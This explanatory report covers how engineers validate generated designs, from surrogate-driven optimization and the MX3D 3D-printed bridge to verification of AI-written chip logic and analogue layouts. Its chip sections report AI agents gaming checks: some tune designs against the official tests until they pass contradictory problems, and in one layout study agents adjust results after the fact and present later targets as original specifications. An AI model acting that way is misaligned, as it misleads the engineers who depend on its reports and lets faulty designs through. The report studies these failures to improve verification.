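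An error in the slope of the predictions can also do harm. Gradient-based optimizers, such as the density method for topology optimization, move in the direction that improves the result fastest. A surrogate that predicts each stress to within 2 percent may still give the wrong direction. *Shape Derivative-Informed Neural Operators with Application to Risk-Averse Shape Optimization* (2026) therefore treats controlling errors in the gradients as just as important as controlling errors in the values. Checkerboard patterns in topology optimization have a related cause, since an error in the optimizer's own analysis also improves its apparent result.

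The basic protection is to run the full solver on the best candidates before anyone relies on them. Engineers can then add these results to the training data and repeat the search, which makes the surrogate more accurate where the search is concentrated. *Adaptive Multi-Fidelity Structural Optimization under Fluid-Structure Interaction* (2026) builds this check into the search for structures in a flow of air or water. A separate model estimates the surrogate's error for each design and triggers the full flow simulation when the estimate is too large. The surrogate then needs to be accurate only in the region that the search explores.

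An experiment in *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* (2026) supports checking designs during the search as well as at the end. In the original procedure, the best design found so far guided the next round, but a poor prediction could cause the wrong design to be chosen as the best. Removing this guidance made the optimization considerably more reliable. The surrogate alone did much worse on devices meant to block a band of frequencies than on those meant to pass one, possibly because designs that pass a band were more common in the design space.

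A final check with the full solver reliably removes designs that the surrogate overrated. It can't recover good designs that the surrogate wrongly rated as poor, because the search never submits them. In the power-module study, the search found no design that beat the original database on ceramic stress, and the researchers suspected the surrogate rather than the optimizers. The solver also has errors. In the same study, the finite element model differed from the measured warping of real modules by 15 to 34 percent, compared with 3 to 6 percent for a commercial model. A design's predicted performance can therefore agree closely with the full solver and still be far from that of the manufactured part.

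Using the surrogate only for a first guess avoids much of the problem, because a flawed guess mostly just makes the optimization take longer. *A surrogate model for topology optimisation of elastic structures via parametric autoencoders* (2025) generates a starting layout with a surrogate, then optimizes it further. These layouts were much closer to the best compliance than ordinary starting points. The surrogate still has the mesh error of the layouts it was trained on.

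### The MX3D bridge

Physical tests are the only way to validate a simulation fully, and they matter most where engineers have little experience. The Dutch company MX3D used welding robots to print a stainless-steel footbridge for a canal in Amsterdam. Ingenia's *3D printing a bridge with a twin* explains that the normal codes for bridges did not cover the material or the design. *Testing and initial verification of the world's first metal 3D printed bridge* (Gardner, Kyvelou and colleagues, 2020) describes tests on small samples of the metal, short lengths of the printed sections under compression, and the complete bridge.

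The small samples gave results that no handbook contained. Heston (2023) reports in *Testing the world's first 3D-printed metal bridge* that researchers cut them along the weld layers, across them and diagonally. The printed steel was stiffest on the diagonal because its crystals had grown in a preferred direction as the metal cooled. Samples with the rough printed surface performed about 20 percent worse than machine-smoothed ones. In compression tests, the printed sections buckled where laser scans had found the largest irregularities, so the researchers could relate the failures to the measured shape.

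*3D printed bridge* (Joosten, 2019) gives the values that the engineering firm Arup derived from the measurements using the Eurocode annex on design assisted by testing.

| Property | Nominal | Measured average | Characteristic | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness of a thin wall (mm) | 3.5 | 3.57 | 3.14 | 2.81 |
| Yield strength, where permanent deformation begins (MPa) | 240 | 267 | 235 | 202 |

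The average wall was slightly thicker and stronger than planned, but thickness and strength varied enough to bring both design values well below nominal. Multiplying the two design values gives 568 newtons per millimetre of wall width, about 60 percent of the figure from the averages. A simulation with the nominal dimensions and strength would have given 840.

Arup and Imperial College London also built separate models of the bridge. Arup used a simplified model for the design, covering all the load combinations. Imperial modelled the curved surfaces in detail, but for a single load case. This is an example of the second-modeller check, and comparing both models with measurements on the bridge was a stronger check than comparing them with each other.

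In 2018, the engineers loaded the bridge with 115 kN vertically, or about 5 kN per square metre, and pushed it sideways. It carried the load, and MX3D showed it to the public with controlled access. In 2019, the engineers tested it at the University of Twente with 20 tonnes, which Ingenia gives as the maximum design load. Heston reports that the bridge moved much as the simulations had predicted.

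The model predicted vibration much less accurately. *Dynamic testing and analysis of the world's first metal 3D printed bridge* (2022) found that people walking on the bridge produced vibrations three times as large as predicted. The bridge vibrated mainly at 5.2 to 5.3 cycles per second, against 4.3 in the model, which used the designed shape and the properties of the small samples. The researchers attributed the errors to the complexity of the structure, an underestimate of the mass that moves, and changes in the bridge's behaviour while people cross it. Strong vibration in a footbridge mainly affects comfort, but the result shows that a model that is accurate for still loads can be badly wrong for moving ones.

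### What one load test leaves open

Bridge engineers use two kinds of load test. A diagnostic test applies a moderate, known load and compares the measured movements with the calculated ones to validate the model. A proof test applies a heavier load to show that the structure can carry it. Neither measures the margin before collapse, because that would require loading the bridge until it failed. A structure that survives a load equal to its design load might fail at 1.1 times that load or at 3 times.

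A load test also happens once, while fatigue builds up over many repetitions. If 1,000 people a day each took 16 steps across the MX3D bridge, it would receive nearly 12 million footfalls in two years. Small flaws in the welds can grow into cracks under this repeated loading. Using cautious assumptions, Arup concluded that workers should repair every flaw deeper than 2 millimetres in the critical areas. Joosten's slide also includes the question "But how to inspect?" Inspection is difficult because the printed surface is uneven and ordinary methods work best on smooth metal.

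A test on a new structure cannot show corrosion, which takes years. A test also covers only the loads that engineers choose to apply. Arup's calculations included a police horse, which puts 7 kN on a single point, but a boat striking the side or a crowd jumping in rhythm would load the bridge differently. Past experience may not include rare loads either. The Hartford roof stood through five winters before the heaviest snowstorm it had faced brought it down, and the Sleipner base was first exposed to its critical water pressure on the day it sank.

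Sensors can fill part of the gap. Instruments on the MX3D bridge measured strain, movement, vibration and temperature, and fed a computer model that researchers could keep comparing with the real bridge. Arup designed the bridge to last five years, but its permit in the city centre lasted two, after which MX3D removed it for further research, according to Parametric Architecture's *MX3D Bridge removed after permit expires and will be relocated*. Two years is too short to learn much about slow corrosion.

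Newer sensors can sit inside the metal. McMahan, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Wireless Sensing of Temperature, Strain and Crack Growth in 3D-Printed Metal Structures*, embedded magnetic materials during printing and read them with a coil on or near the surface. They detected growing fatigue cracks thousands of load cycles before failure. Whether that is enough warning depends on the structure. A bridge would take centuries to go through several thousand severe storms, but a vibrating machine part can go through that many cycles in a few minutes.

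## Checking generated logic for digital chips

Digital circuits are much easier to test than bridges, because every signal is either 0 or 1 and a simulator can reproduce the logic exactly. But even millions of tests cover only a tiny share of the inputs a chip could receive, and every test depends on someone's idea of what the circuit should do.

### Four ways to judge RTL code

The simplest check on code from a language model is to compile it. Compiling catches undeclared signals and syntax errors but not wrong behaviour. A testbench checks behaviour by running the circuit on chosen inputs.

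An assertion is a statement about the circuit that must always hold, for example that every request gets a reply within three clock cycles. A simulator can check for violations while the tests run, or a solver, a program that searches for logical contradictions, can try to prove that no input causes one. The fourth check, formal equivalence checking, tries to prove that the generated circuit gives the same outputs for every input as a trusted version of the circuit, called the reference.

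Code can pass the first two checks and still be wrong. *Benchmarking LLMs for Verilog Design Flows* (Chakravertty, Koshti and colleagues, 2026) reports that small language models writing traffic-light controllers repeatedly left out the default branch, which decides what the circuit does in a state that the code doesn't list. The controllers passed simulation because the testbench never put them in such a state. They failed only when software tried to turn the code into logic gates.

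### What a million tests can miss

A 64-bit adder, like the one the ChipOmni agent got wrong, has 2¹²⁸ possible input pairs. A simulator testing a billion pairs per second would need about 10²² years to try them all, so engineers test a sample.

If a fault affects a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a fault that appears once in 9 billion inputs, the chances of finding it are:

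| Random tests | Chance of seeing the fault at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.01% |
| 1 billion | 11% |
| 9 billion | 63% |
| 27 billion | 95% |

In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that Intel's Pentium processor was giving wrong results when he added up reciprocals of prime numbers. The lookup table it used for division was missing several entries. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, for example, gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel estimated that the fault would affect one in 9 billion random divisions, but it eventually offered to replace the chips and took a charge of $475 million. Within two years, computer scientists had shown that formal methods could expose the missing entries.

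Intel argued that an ordinary spreadsheet user would encounter the fault once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold computers containing the chip, replied that a spreadsheet recalculating for 15 minutes a day could encounter it every 24 days, partly because the numbers in spreadsheets are not random. So a chip's failure rate on random inputs can be a poor guide to its failure rate in use.

Carefully chosen tests can do much better than random ones. In 64-bit addition, only about one in 4 × 10¹⁹ random pairs of numbers produces a carry that starts at the lowest digit and runs through all 64. An engineer can test this case directly by adding 1 to a number whose binary digits are all ones. Chosen tests cover only the difficult cases that somebody has thought of.

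Memory makes testing harder because the output depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one. *AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked four coding agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to write circuits that run a language model. Such a circuit produces text one piece at a time and stores intermediate results for later steps. In a small example from the paper, the circuit stores a result twice if the next part of the chip is busy. The stored data is wrong from step 2 and the scores for possible next words are wrong from step 5, but the chosen word is not wrong until step 6. The circuit would therefore pass a test that checks only the first four words.

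The agents could run public tests as they worked, and Wang and colleagues then graded the finished designs on hidden tests. Depending on the agent, 48 to 61 percent of attempts were accepted, but 148 designs that passed every public test failed the final grading. The researchers later gave 69 accepted designs new inputs, and 45 failed at least once within the number of steps the original tests had covered.

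The accepted designs were correct on 96 percent of the new sequences, but a chip with any of the faults that caused the failures would be defective. Of the 85 failing sequences, just 9 involved only new text. The rest added a delay in the memory, a reset in the middle of use, or a memory that already held data. In 17 of the 85, the output was correct at the end of the test and only the stored data was wrong.

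The agents succeeded more often when the tests gave more detailed feedback. In a separate experiment on three of the tasks, 144 of 384 attempts succeeded when the tests reported only wrong outputs, and 295 succeeded when the tests also reported the first wrong item in memory.

A design can fail because of a single untested input. In Gou, Yang and colleagues' *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents had to rebuild 18 circuits that they could operate only through the input and output pins. Claude Opus 5.5 rebuilt a network circuit and tested addresses near the edge of the local network, but not 255.255.255.255, which sends a message to every device on that network. The circuit failed 25 of the 169 hidden tests for this reason alone. Gou and colleagues add that even a design that passes all the hidden tests may differ from the original on untested inputs.

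### How an equivalence check works

An equivalence check avoids sampling altogether. Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues (2025), in *NotSoTiny*, explain the procedure they used with Yosys, a free tool for processing chip designs:

1. Yosys loads the reference and the generated circuit and converts both to the same internal form.
2. It joins them into one larger circuit that feeds both the same inputs and compares each pair of outputs. A final signal is 1 only if every pair matches.
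3. A solver searches for any input that would make the final signal 0. If it finds one, it reports that input as a counterexample, which shows the engineer exactly where the circuits differ. If it proves that no such input exists, the circuits are equivalent.

The solver can compare the circuits without trying every input. Suppose both are adders that work digit by digit. The solver can prove them equivalent by showing that, at each position, the same two bits and the same incoming carry produce the same sum bit and outgoing carry in both circuits. That takes eight cases for each of the 64 positions, or 512 in total, to cover all 2¹²⁸ pairs.

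Some comparisons have no such chain of small steps. Two multipliers may add up their intermediate results in different orders, so that little inside them matches, and the solver may run for days without an answer. *RTLREX* (2026), which recovers readable code from networks of gates, therefore allows three results: equivalent, not equivalent (with a counterexample) and unknown, which includes running out of time. An agent or script that treats "unknown" as a pass accepts a circuit that has not been proved equivalent.

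Circuits with memory need an extra argument, called induction. The solver first shows that the two circuits agree for a certain number of cycles after a reset. It then shows that whenever they have agreed for that many cycles in a row, they must agree in the next one. If both parts succeed, the circuits agree forever, whereas the first part alone covers only the opening cycles. Ghorab and colleagues used 30 cycles and warn that their check could miss faults that appear only after a longer sequence. The check also assumes that the two circuits start from comparable states.

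Their work also shows that the method itself often gets stuck. To find tasks that the standard script could handle, they compared each reference circuit with itself, which should always succeed. Only 1,114 of 3,062 tasks passed. An expert could probably have made the check work for many of the others by adjusting the script, but a company that relies on an automatic check would face the same problem.

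### What a proof leaves out

Equivalence checking needs a reference, and a new design usually doesn't have one. Engineers in industry mainly use it to confirm that a later version of a circuit, such as the network of gates, still matches the RTL code. To check the RTL code itself, they generally have to write assertions and prove them.

The solver looks for a sequence of inputs that violates the assertion, much as it looks for a difference between two circuits. The result covers only what the assertion states. For example, if several parts of a chip share a memory, an assertion might require that no two of them have access at the same time. A circuit that never gives any part access would satisfy this assertion, even though the memory would be unusable.

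An assertion can also be true but useless because its triggering condition can never occur. For example, "Whenever the error signal appears, the chip stops" holds in any circuit whose error signal can never appear. Engineers call this vacuity and guard against it by using the solver to show that the condition can occur.

In *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (Tran, 2026), GPT-4o, an older model, wrote assertions for six small circuits with one fault each and tried to repair the circuits. It fixed an arithmetic unit in all five runs, and the solver proved the repair correct. It never completed the task for any of the other five circuits.

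One of the failures was a counter that the model had repaired correctly. The vacuity check required the counter to reach 255, which takes about 256 cycles, but the search stopped long before that. Another circuit was supposed to share access by taking turns, which requires storing whose turn was last. The circuit's declared form had no memory, so no repair could have satisfied the specification.

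Tran also found a false pass in Yosys. When the assertions were in a module in a separate file that the tool had to attach to the circuit, Yosys discarded them with only a generic notice. The solver had nothing to check, so it reported success on a faulty circuit. The same circuit failed when Tran put the assertions inside it. A simple precaution is to confirm that the check fails on a circuit with a known fault.

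### Why benchmark scores differ so much

Published scores for AI-written RTL code range from about 20 percent to over 95 percent, sometimes for models of similar strength. Much of the difference comes from how the code is checked. Ghorab and colleagues took real designs from Tiny Tapeout, a programme that manufactures small open-source circuits, removed one module at a time, and asked 11 language models to write the missing part. Code that compiled passed the project's own testbench 95 to 97 percent of the time, but the typical testbench exercised only about 67 percent of the code and contained a single check.

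The best model, Qwen3-Coder, wrote code that compiled in 86.8 percent of tasks, but the solver could prove it equivalent to the original in only 23.4 percent. The next three models scored between 19 and 21 percent on the equivalence check.

These figures probably understate the models' ability somewhat. The models had no written specification and had to infer the module's job from the surrounding code. A module could also fail because it differed from the original on inputs that the rest of the chip never sends. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier. The testbench figures are much less accurate, though, because most of the testbenches checked almost nothing.

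The size and familiarity of the task also matter. *RTL-BenchLS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models on three sets of problems, in which each problem is to write one module from a written description. VerilogEval and RTLLM are older public collections of mostly small circuits.

| Model | VerilogEval | RTLLM | RTL-BenchLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.1% | 74.2% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.1% | 68.2% | 54.6% |
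| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5% | 74.0% | 38.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 53.2% | 49.8% | 19.7% |

A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 74.2 percent on the single modules in RTL-BenchLS. On whole projects, with at most an hour for each, it passed only 20.8 percent of the test points, which are separate checks on parts of each project. Agents did much better on circuits of many thousands of lines in Wang and colleagues' AIChipBench experiments, where they had between 5 and 30 hours. They succeeded in 48 to 79 percent of attempts when they adapted a working design, but in only 26 to 40 percent when they built a full-size one from a list of its connections.

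Older problems may also be easier because the models have seen the answers. Ghorab and colleagues tested 11 language models and found the RTLLM reference solutions consistently more predictable than those for their own problems. This is only indirect evidence of memorization, since simple code is also easier to predict.

Some of the benchmark problems are faulty. Li, Mandell and Pan (2026), in *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement*, audited VerilogEval, RTLLM and part of a newer set, ChipBench, and found 26 defective problems out of 236. In nine, the testbench contradicts the description. In another nine, the testbench is unreliable, and some of these reject even the reference design. The other eight have ambiguous descriptions, but only one reading passes. *RTL-BenchMT* (2026) reports more trivial defects, such as a testbench that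 requires a module name missing from the description.

Li and colleagues then used the faulty problems to detect a form of cheating. Some agents can run the official testbench while they work, so they can adjust a design until it passes, even if it doesn't match the description. The table shows how many problems each method passed with Gemini 4 Argon. MAGE and ACE-RTL are systems of cooperating agents.

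| Method | Could run the official tests | Sound problems (210) | Contradictory problems (9) | All defective problems (26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer from the model | No | 200 | 1 | 11 |
| MAGE | No | 202 | 1 | 11 |
| MAGE | Yes | 210 | 8 | 23 |
| ACE-RTL | Yes | 210 | 8 | 21 |

A design can pass a contradictory problem only by violating the description, so eight passes out of nine is a bad sign. It also casts doubt on the perfect scores on the sound problems, because the agents were working towards the same tests used to grade them. But the gap on sound problems is only 8 to 10 out of 210, and current models can clearly write small circuits without help. Testing models on small, familiar modules is no longer a useful way to tell whether they can be trusted with a chip.

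### Tests and assertions from the same model

Writing tests takes so much time that engineers would like language models to write them too. According to the survey *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026), three successive methods for generating testbenches produced correct ones in 52, 70 and 72 percent of cases. Newer models probably do better, but a wrong testbench can waste time by rejecting a correct design or hide faults by passing a flawed one.

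*VHDLSuite* (2026) describes a case in which one model wrote both a circuit and its testbench, and the circuit kept failing. The circuit was correct, but the model had miscalculated one of the expected answers. It corrected that answer on the third round of repairs, and the unchanged circuit passed all 132 checks. With fewer rounds, the researchers' software would have discarded a correct design.

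Passing a faulty circuit is more dangerous than rejecting a correct one because no failed test reveals the error. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) describes a circuit that collects eight bits and then signals that they are ready. Its specification allowed the signal to come either with the eighth bit or one cycle later. Both readings are reasonable, but a neighbouring circuit that expects the other timing will read the wrong data. If one model writes both the circuit and the test from the same reading, the test will pass despite the mismatch.

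Generating more candidates does not fix a model's misreading of the specification. *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* (2026) generates ten versions of each circuit and checks them all against one set of assertions from the same model. If the assertions contain the misreading, they will steer all ten versions towards the same mistake. The study's final scores come from independent tests, but a team designing a new chip has no official answers to check against.

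Assertions written from the finished code have a related weakness. *From Language to Logic* (Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar, 2026) presents an agent that writes assertions from a description and the RTL code, then revises any that the solver rejects. The paper reports 82.0 percent functional correctness, up from 43.2 percent for the same model without tools, but it counts an assertion as correct when the solver proves it true of the existing code. If the code has a bug, an assertion that describes the bug will pass, while one that states the right behaviour will fail and go back for revision. Only 20 of the 101 cases that began with a disproved assertion ended with a full set of proofs, and the other 81 might be the most useful for finding bugs.

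Generated tests can still find faults that people miss. *An Agentic Python Framework for LLM-Driven UVM Testbench Synthesis* (2026) describes testing a bridge, a circuit that passes data between two kinds of connection on a chip. The generated testbench showed that the bridge sometimes carried out the same transfer twice, a fault that both the manual testbench and one from a standard generator had missed. The fault occurred only when one transfer immediately followed another and the receiver was slow. The generated testbench caught it because its plan required testing that combination and it counted the transfers on both sides of the bridge.

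A second language model can review the code, although its verdict may be right for the wrong reason. In one case from *RTLReviewBench* (2026), GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a circuit with a faulty reset, but neither noticed the fault. They objected to a different line, which was legal. Overall, *RTLReviewBench* found that such reviewers rarely miss bugs but routinely reject correct code, so engineers may soon learn to ignore them.

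It is probably safest for a person, or at least a different model working only from the specification, to write the tests without seeing the circuit. The circuit and its tests are then less likely to share a mistake, though an ambiguous sentence in the specification can still cause the same mistake in both.

### Starting from a contract

Some researchers have instead tried to make the specification precise enough to check. Li and colleagues have a language model translate the request into a formal contract, a short set of mathematical conditions. The model then turns the contract into a circuit in small steps, and a proof checker called Dafny must verify each one before the next begins.

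An example is a circuit that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. The contract requires the greatest common divisor of the two stored numbers to stay the same. The model generates a step that subtracts the smaller number from the larger, and Dafny verifies that this step meets the contract. Starting from 18 and 12, the circuit stores 6 and 12, then 6 and 6, which gives the answer 6.

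A circuit that never changes either number would also satisfy the simplified contract. Li and colleagues close this gap with a separate proof that the sum of the two numbers keeps falling until they are equal. Someone had to notice that this proof was missing, because no proof checker would have reported its absence.

On the 210 sound problems, the method passed 201 without seeing the official tests, about the same as the model alone. Its advantage is that each design comes with a proof that it satisfies its contract, and a record linking every line of code to the requirement it implements. The method does not prove that the contract matches what the customer meant. The software checks the contract for inconsistencies, and a language model compares a plain-language version with the original request, but Li and colleagues still rely on engineers to confirm the match.

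Many engineers find formal contracts hard to read. *LLM-Enabled Behavior Driven Development Workflow for Formally Verified Hardware Designs* (Müller, Liu and Drechsler, 2026) uses structured sentences instead. A scenario for addition might read, "Given two operands and the code for 'add', when the clock ticks, then the result should be A + B." One agent writes the scenarios, a second turns them into RTL code and a third turns them into assertions. An error in a scenario would carry into both the code and the assertions, but a person can read and correct the scenarios before the other two are generated.

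With Claude Sonnet 5, this method produced working code for 89.1 percent of the VerilogEval problems but only 31.1 percent of ChipBench's. When Müller and colleagues checked the generated assertions against correct reference designs, the solver could prove only about 43 percent of them, and the assertions covered 40 to 44 percent of the design's behaviour by the checking tool's measure. On one set of problems, a simpler method had a higher proof rate, 67.8 percent, but its assertions covered only 15.5 percent of the behaviour. A high proof rate is easy to reach with assertions that check very little, so a report on generated assertions should give both the proof rate and the coverage.

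Formal contracts can also help find unclear requirements before anyone builds the circuit. Li and colleagues asked the model to list what the contract left open and to produce five different designs for each faulty problem. For the ambiguous problems, at least two of the five designs behaved differently from each other. An engineer could show the customer an input on which the designs differ and ask which result is right.

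## Checking analogue circuits, layouts and safety-critical chips

Even when a chip's logic provably satisfies its contract, new faults can enter when software turns the code into millions of shapes in silicon and metal. Automatic layout checks catch most of these faults in digital chips. Analogue circuits, in which the exact voltage matters, go through the same checks, but passing them is much weaker evidence that the circuit will work.

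### Design rules, connections, timing and power

The design rule check compares every shape in the layout with the factory's list of minimum widths, gaps and overlaps. In SKY130, a manufacturing process whose rules are public, wires in the first main metal layer must be at least 0.14 micrometres wide and 0.14 micrometres apart. Wires closer than that could merge during manufacture. The check has no information about which wires should connect.

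The layout-versus-schematic check compares the connections in the layout with those in the intended circuit. The program recognises a transistor wherever a strip of gate material crosses a strip of active silicon, then follows the metal to find what each terminal connects to. This exposes a missing wire or an accidental short, but not a badly chosen transistor size, because the layout copies that size from the intended circuit.

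Timing analysis adds up the delays along every path between two storage cells, without simulating any inputs. If the clock beats every 10 nanoseconds, the slowest path takes 9.2, and the receiving cell needs its data 0.3 nanoseconds before the beat, the path has 0.5 nanoseconds to spare. The analysis also checks for signals that arrive so early that they overwrite the old value before the receiving cell has stored it. Running the chip at a lower clock speed can often fix a slow path, but not an early signal, because that conflict happens around a single beat, however far apart the beats are. An early signal therefore usually requires a respin.

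Power analysis matters partly because the current a chip draws affects its timing. Current reaches the gates through thin wires that have some resistance. If 2 amperes flow through 0.05 ohms, the voltage drops by 0.1 volts, so gates designed for 0.9 volts receive only 0.8 and switch more slowly. A path that passed the timing analysis at full voltage may then fail. Engineers also check that no wire carries so much current that its metal atoms gradually move and the wire breaks.

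These checks all apply fixed rules, so they can reject a generated layout however plausible it looks. *From Prompts to Silicon* (2026) describes a design competition in which students used a language model to write and revise RTL code, while simulators, timing analysis and layout checks determined whether each revision was acceptable. Eleven designs passed physical sign-off and went forward for manufacture. Students produced two, and mentors and professional engineers finished the other nine.

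### Corners and random variation

Transistor speed varies between manufacturing batches, supply voltages drift, and chips heat up. Engineers therefore repeat the analysis at extreme combinations of process, voltage and temperature, known as corners. Five kinds of batch, three voltages and three temperatures give 45 combinations. If transistors in a slow batch add 15 percent to the 9.2-nanosecond path, it takes 10.6 nanoseconds and misses the clock beat.

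Analogue circuits must meet many specifications at every corner. *AnalogScout* (2026) tested language-model agents and conventional optimizers that choose transistor sizes for amplifiers. Independent programs re-measured 156 cases from all the methods at every corner, and 46 failed. Forty failed only because a transistor had less than the required 50-millivolt reserve, which keeps it in its proper working range. The design loop had checked that reserve only under typical conditions. The other six missed a specification by at most 0.5 percent.

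Most failures in the Vibe Building experiment also concerned a rule that the loop did not fully apply, in that case the beam rule. Language models were not the only cause, since a conventional optimizer failed in 3 of its 12 cases, about the same rate as *AnalogScout*'s agents, which failed in 29 of 111.

Transistors side by side on the same chip also differ slightly at random, which corners do not capture. Engineers estimate the effect with a Monte Carlo simulation, which randomly varies the transistors in many copies of the circuit and counts how many copies still meet the specifications. One of *AnalogScout*'s best amplifiers met them in 91.4 percent of 500 copies, against a target of 95 percent. Even if all 500 had passed, the true failure rate could still be about 0.6 percent. That may be acceptable for a single amplifier, but at that rate a chip with 1,000 copies would almost certainly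 contain a bad one.

### Why an analogue circuit cannot be proved correct like digital logic

The equivalence check for a 64-bit adder could reduce 2¹²⁸ input pairs to 512 small cases because each digital gate pushes its output back towards 0 or 1. This removes small disturbances, so the solver can ignore voltages. Analogue circuits have no such correction. In an amplifier, 0.701 volts and 0.702 volts are different signals, and the output depends on the exact properties of each transistor, the temperature, the length of every wire and whatever runs beside it.

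Analogue specifications also usually have no exact right answer to prove. A specification might require distortion to stay below a limit, which thousands of different circuits could satisfy. Researchers can calculate guaranteed bounds on the behaviour of some small analogue circuits, but these bounds apply only to the equations in the model, so they don't account for the coupling between two wires if the model omits it. Engineers therefore simulate many sampled conditions and then measure the manufactured chip. In the 2020 edition of an industry survey, analogue tuning contributed to 41 percent of respins, which Siemens (2021) described as a huge increase.

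### Thompson's evolved circuit

A much older experiment shows that a circuit can depend on something missing from its wiring diagram. In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used a genetic algorithm to configure an FPGA to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the task in detail.

This would be easy with a clock, but the circuit had no clock and no external parts that could measure time. It had only 100 logic cells in a corner of the chip, and each cell reacts in less than 5 nanoseconds. A single cycle of the faster tone lasts about 20,000 times longer.

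The algorithm started with 50 random configurations of 1,800 bits. It loaded each one into the real chip, played ten half-second tones and scored it by the difference in average output voltage between the two frequencies. The best configurations produced the next generation, with some random changes. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts with no visible errors.

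Thompson then forced cells to a constant value to find which ones affected performance. Only 32 of the 100 did. Several of those had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse without them, in one case severely. Thompson suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the shared power wiring or electromagnetic coupling. An equivalence check would have found the circuit logically identical with and without these cells.

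The circuit worked perfectly across the range of about 10 °C in which it had evolved. At 43 °C and 23.5 °C, its output began to flicker. When Thompson moved the configuration to a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. Another configuration from the final population worked almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

The 1997 paper describes moving the circuit only within one chip, although accounts of this experiment often say that it failed on other chips. Thompson did expect trouble on other chips, and he proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures. The experiment shows that physical tests can be too narrow. Thompson tested every design on real hardware, which is the best kind of validation, but only on one chip and over a narrow range of temperatures.

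### Analogue layouts from language-model agents

Current agents mostly test their designs in simulation, so they can miss effects that the simulation omits. Yoshioka (2026), in *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, used general-purpose coding agents to take several analogue and mixed-signal circuits from a written specification to a finished SKY130 layout. One was an 11-bit converter, which turns a voltage into one of 2,048 numbers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 designed it, starting from a cleaned-up description of an earlier human design.

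The main measure of a converter is the strength of its signal relative to noise and distortion, in decibels (dB). Roughly 6 dB correspond to one usable bit. Yoshioka required at least 60 dB after layout.

| Stage | Signal quality (dB) | Usable bits |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit diagram, before layout | 66.0 | 10.7 |
| First layout, as the agent reported it | 67.0 | 10.8 |
| First layout, with the wiring modelled correctly | 57.7 | 9.3 |
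| Final layout | 63.7 | 10.3 |

The agent's report was wrong because the program that estimates the wires' unwanted resistance and capacitance had treated the capacitance between pairs of signal wires as capacitance to ground. The simulation therefore left out interference between the wires, which appeared when a better model was used. The layout had already passed the design rule and layout-versus-schematic checks.

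The agent then removed one type of wiring effect at a time and found that the smallest capacitors, which were scattered across the array, had longer wires and so picked up more interference. It moved them to the centre, which recovered about 70 percent of the loss. Nobody intervened, and the whole job took 18.9 hours.

Other runs produced false passes that looked more like wishful reporting. In a run without the earlier design, a helper agent changed the weights of the converter's digits after seeing the result, then reported a pass at 61.8 dB. A real chip could not use those weights without a calibration step that the design lacked. In a separate test, Gemini 4 Neon laid out a 13-bit converter in 28.6 minutes, but it reached 67.3 dB, short of its own 74 dB target. It reported 70.6 dB after a similar adjustment and listed targets it had set afterwards as if they were initial specifications.

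Yoshioka caught the problems in the 11-bit runs by separating verification from design. A supervising agent, also a language model, reran the layout checks and recalculated the results from the raw simulated waveforms. This worked because the supervisor didn't rely on the design agent's account of the results. It could still miss errors in the transistor models, since both agents used the same ones.

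Every critical failure in the study was in a layout that passed the design rule and layout-versus-schematic checks. Yoshioka also excluded random mismatch between transistors, interference through the power supply and silicon, and protection against static electricity. Nobody has manufactured the circuits, so "sign-off" here means much less than it does for a commercial chip.

### Generated circuits that engineers built and measured

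Some generated radio circuits have been through the harder test. A common design method divides a small area of circuit board into square pixels, each either metal or empty, and searches for a pattern with the right electrical response. In *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design*, Zhou, Bannister and colleagues (2026) used a 13 by 13 grid, which allows about 7 × 10⁵⁰ patterns. They trained a neural network on 100,000 simulated layouts, plus rotated and mirrored copies, and a genetic algorithm used the network's predictions to find a filter.

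The researchers' filter passes signals up to 7 gigahertz (GHz), losing less than 8 percent of the power, and blocks more than 99 percent of the power above 9.5 GHz. The measurements agreed closely with the simulation. The researchers also scanned the electric field above the board, because it is hard to tell from the pattern how the filter works. At low frequencies, the signal followed a continuous metal path, much like an ordinary transmission line. That is reassuring, because engineers understand transmission lines well and can predict what might disrupt them.

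Amplifiers are harder to predict because they contain transistors whose behaviour changes with power. *Deep Learning-Driven Black-Box Doherty Power Amplifier With Pixelated Output Combiner* (Zhou, Chang and Widén, 2026) describes two amplifiers for mobile networks built with the same approach. The generated part combines the output of two transistors.

| Measure at 2.75 GHz | Simulated, both amplifiers | Measured, amplifier 1 | Measured, amplifier 2 |
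|---|---|---|---|
| Peak output power | above 26 watts | 26 watts | 30 watts |
| Efficiency at peak power | above 78% | 74% | 76% |
| Efficiency at one-eighth of peak power | above 60% | 55% | 51% |

The gap is largest at low power, where such amplifiers spend most of their time. At 60 percent efficiency, an amplifier wastes 0.67 watts as heat for each watt it transmits, and at 51 percent it wastes 0.96. Cooling sized from the simulation would have been inadequate. The measured amplifiers are still among the most efficient of their kind. The gap may come from the transistor models rather than the generated pattern, but the experiment did not separate the two.

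*Simulator-Refined Diffusion for Radio-Frequency Inverse Design* (2026) warns that its simulator-based method is not sufficient validation for manufacturing or safety-critical use, and recommends expert review and physical tests.

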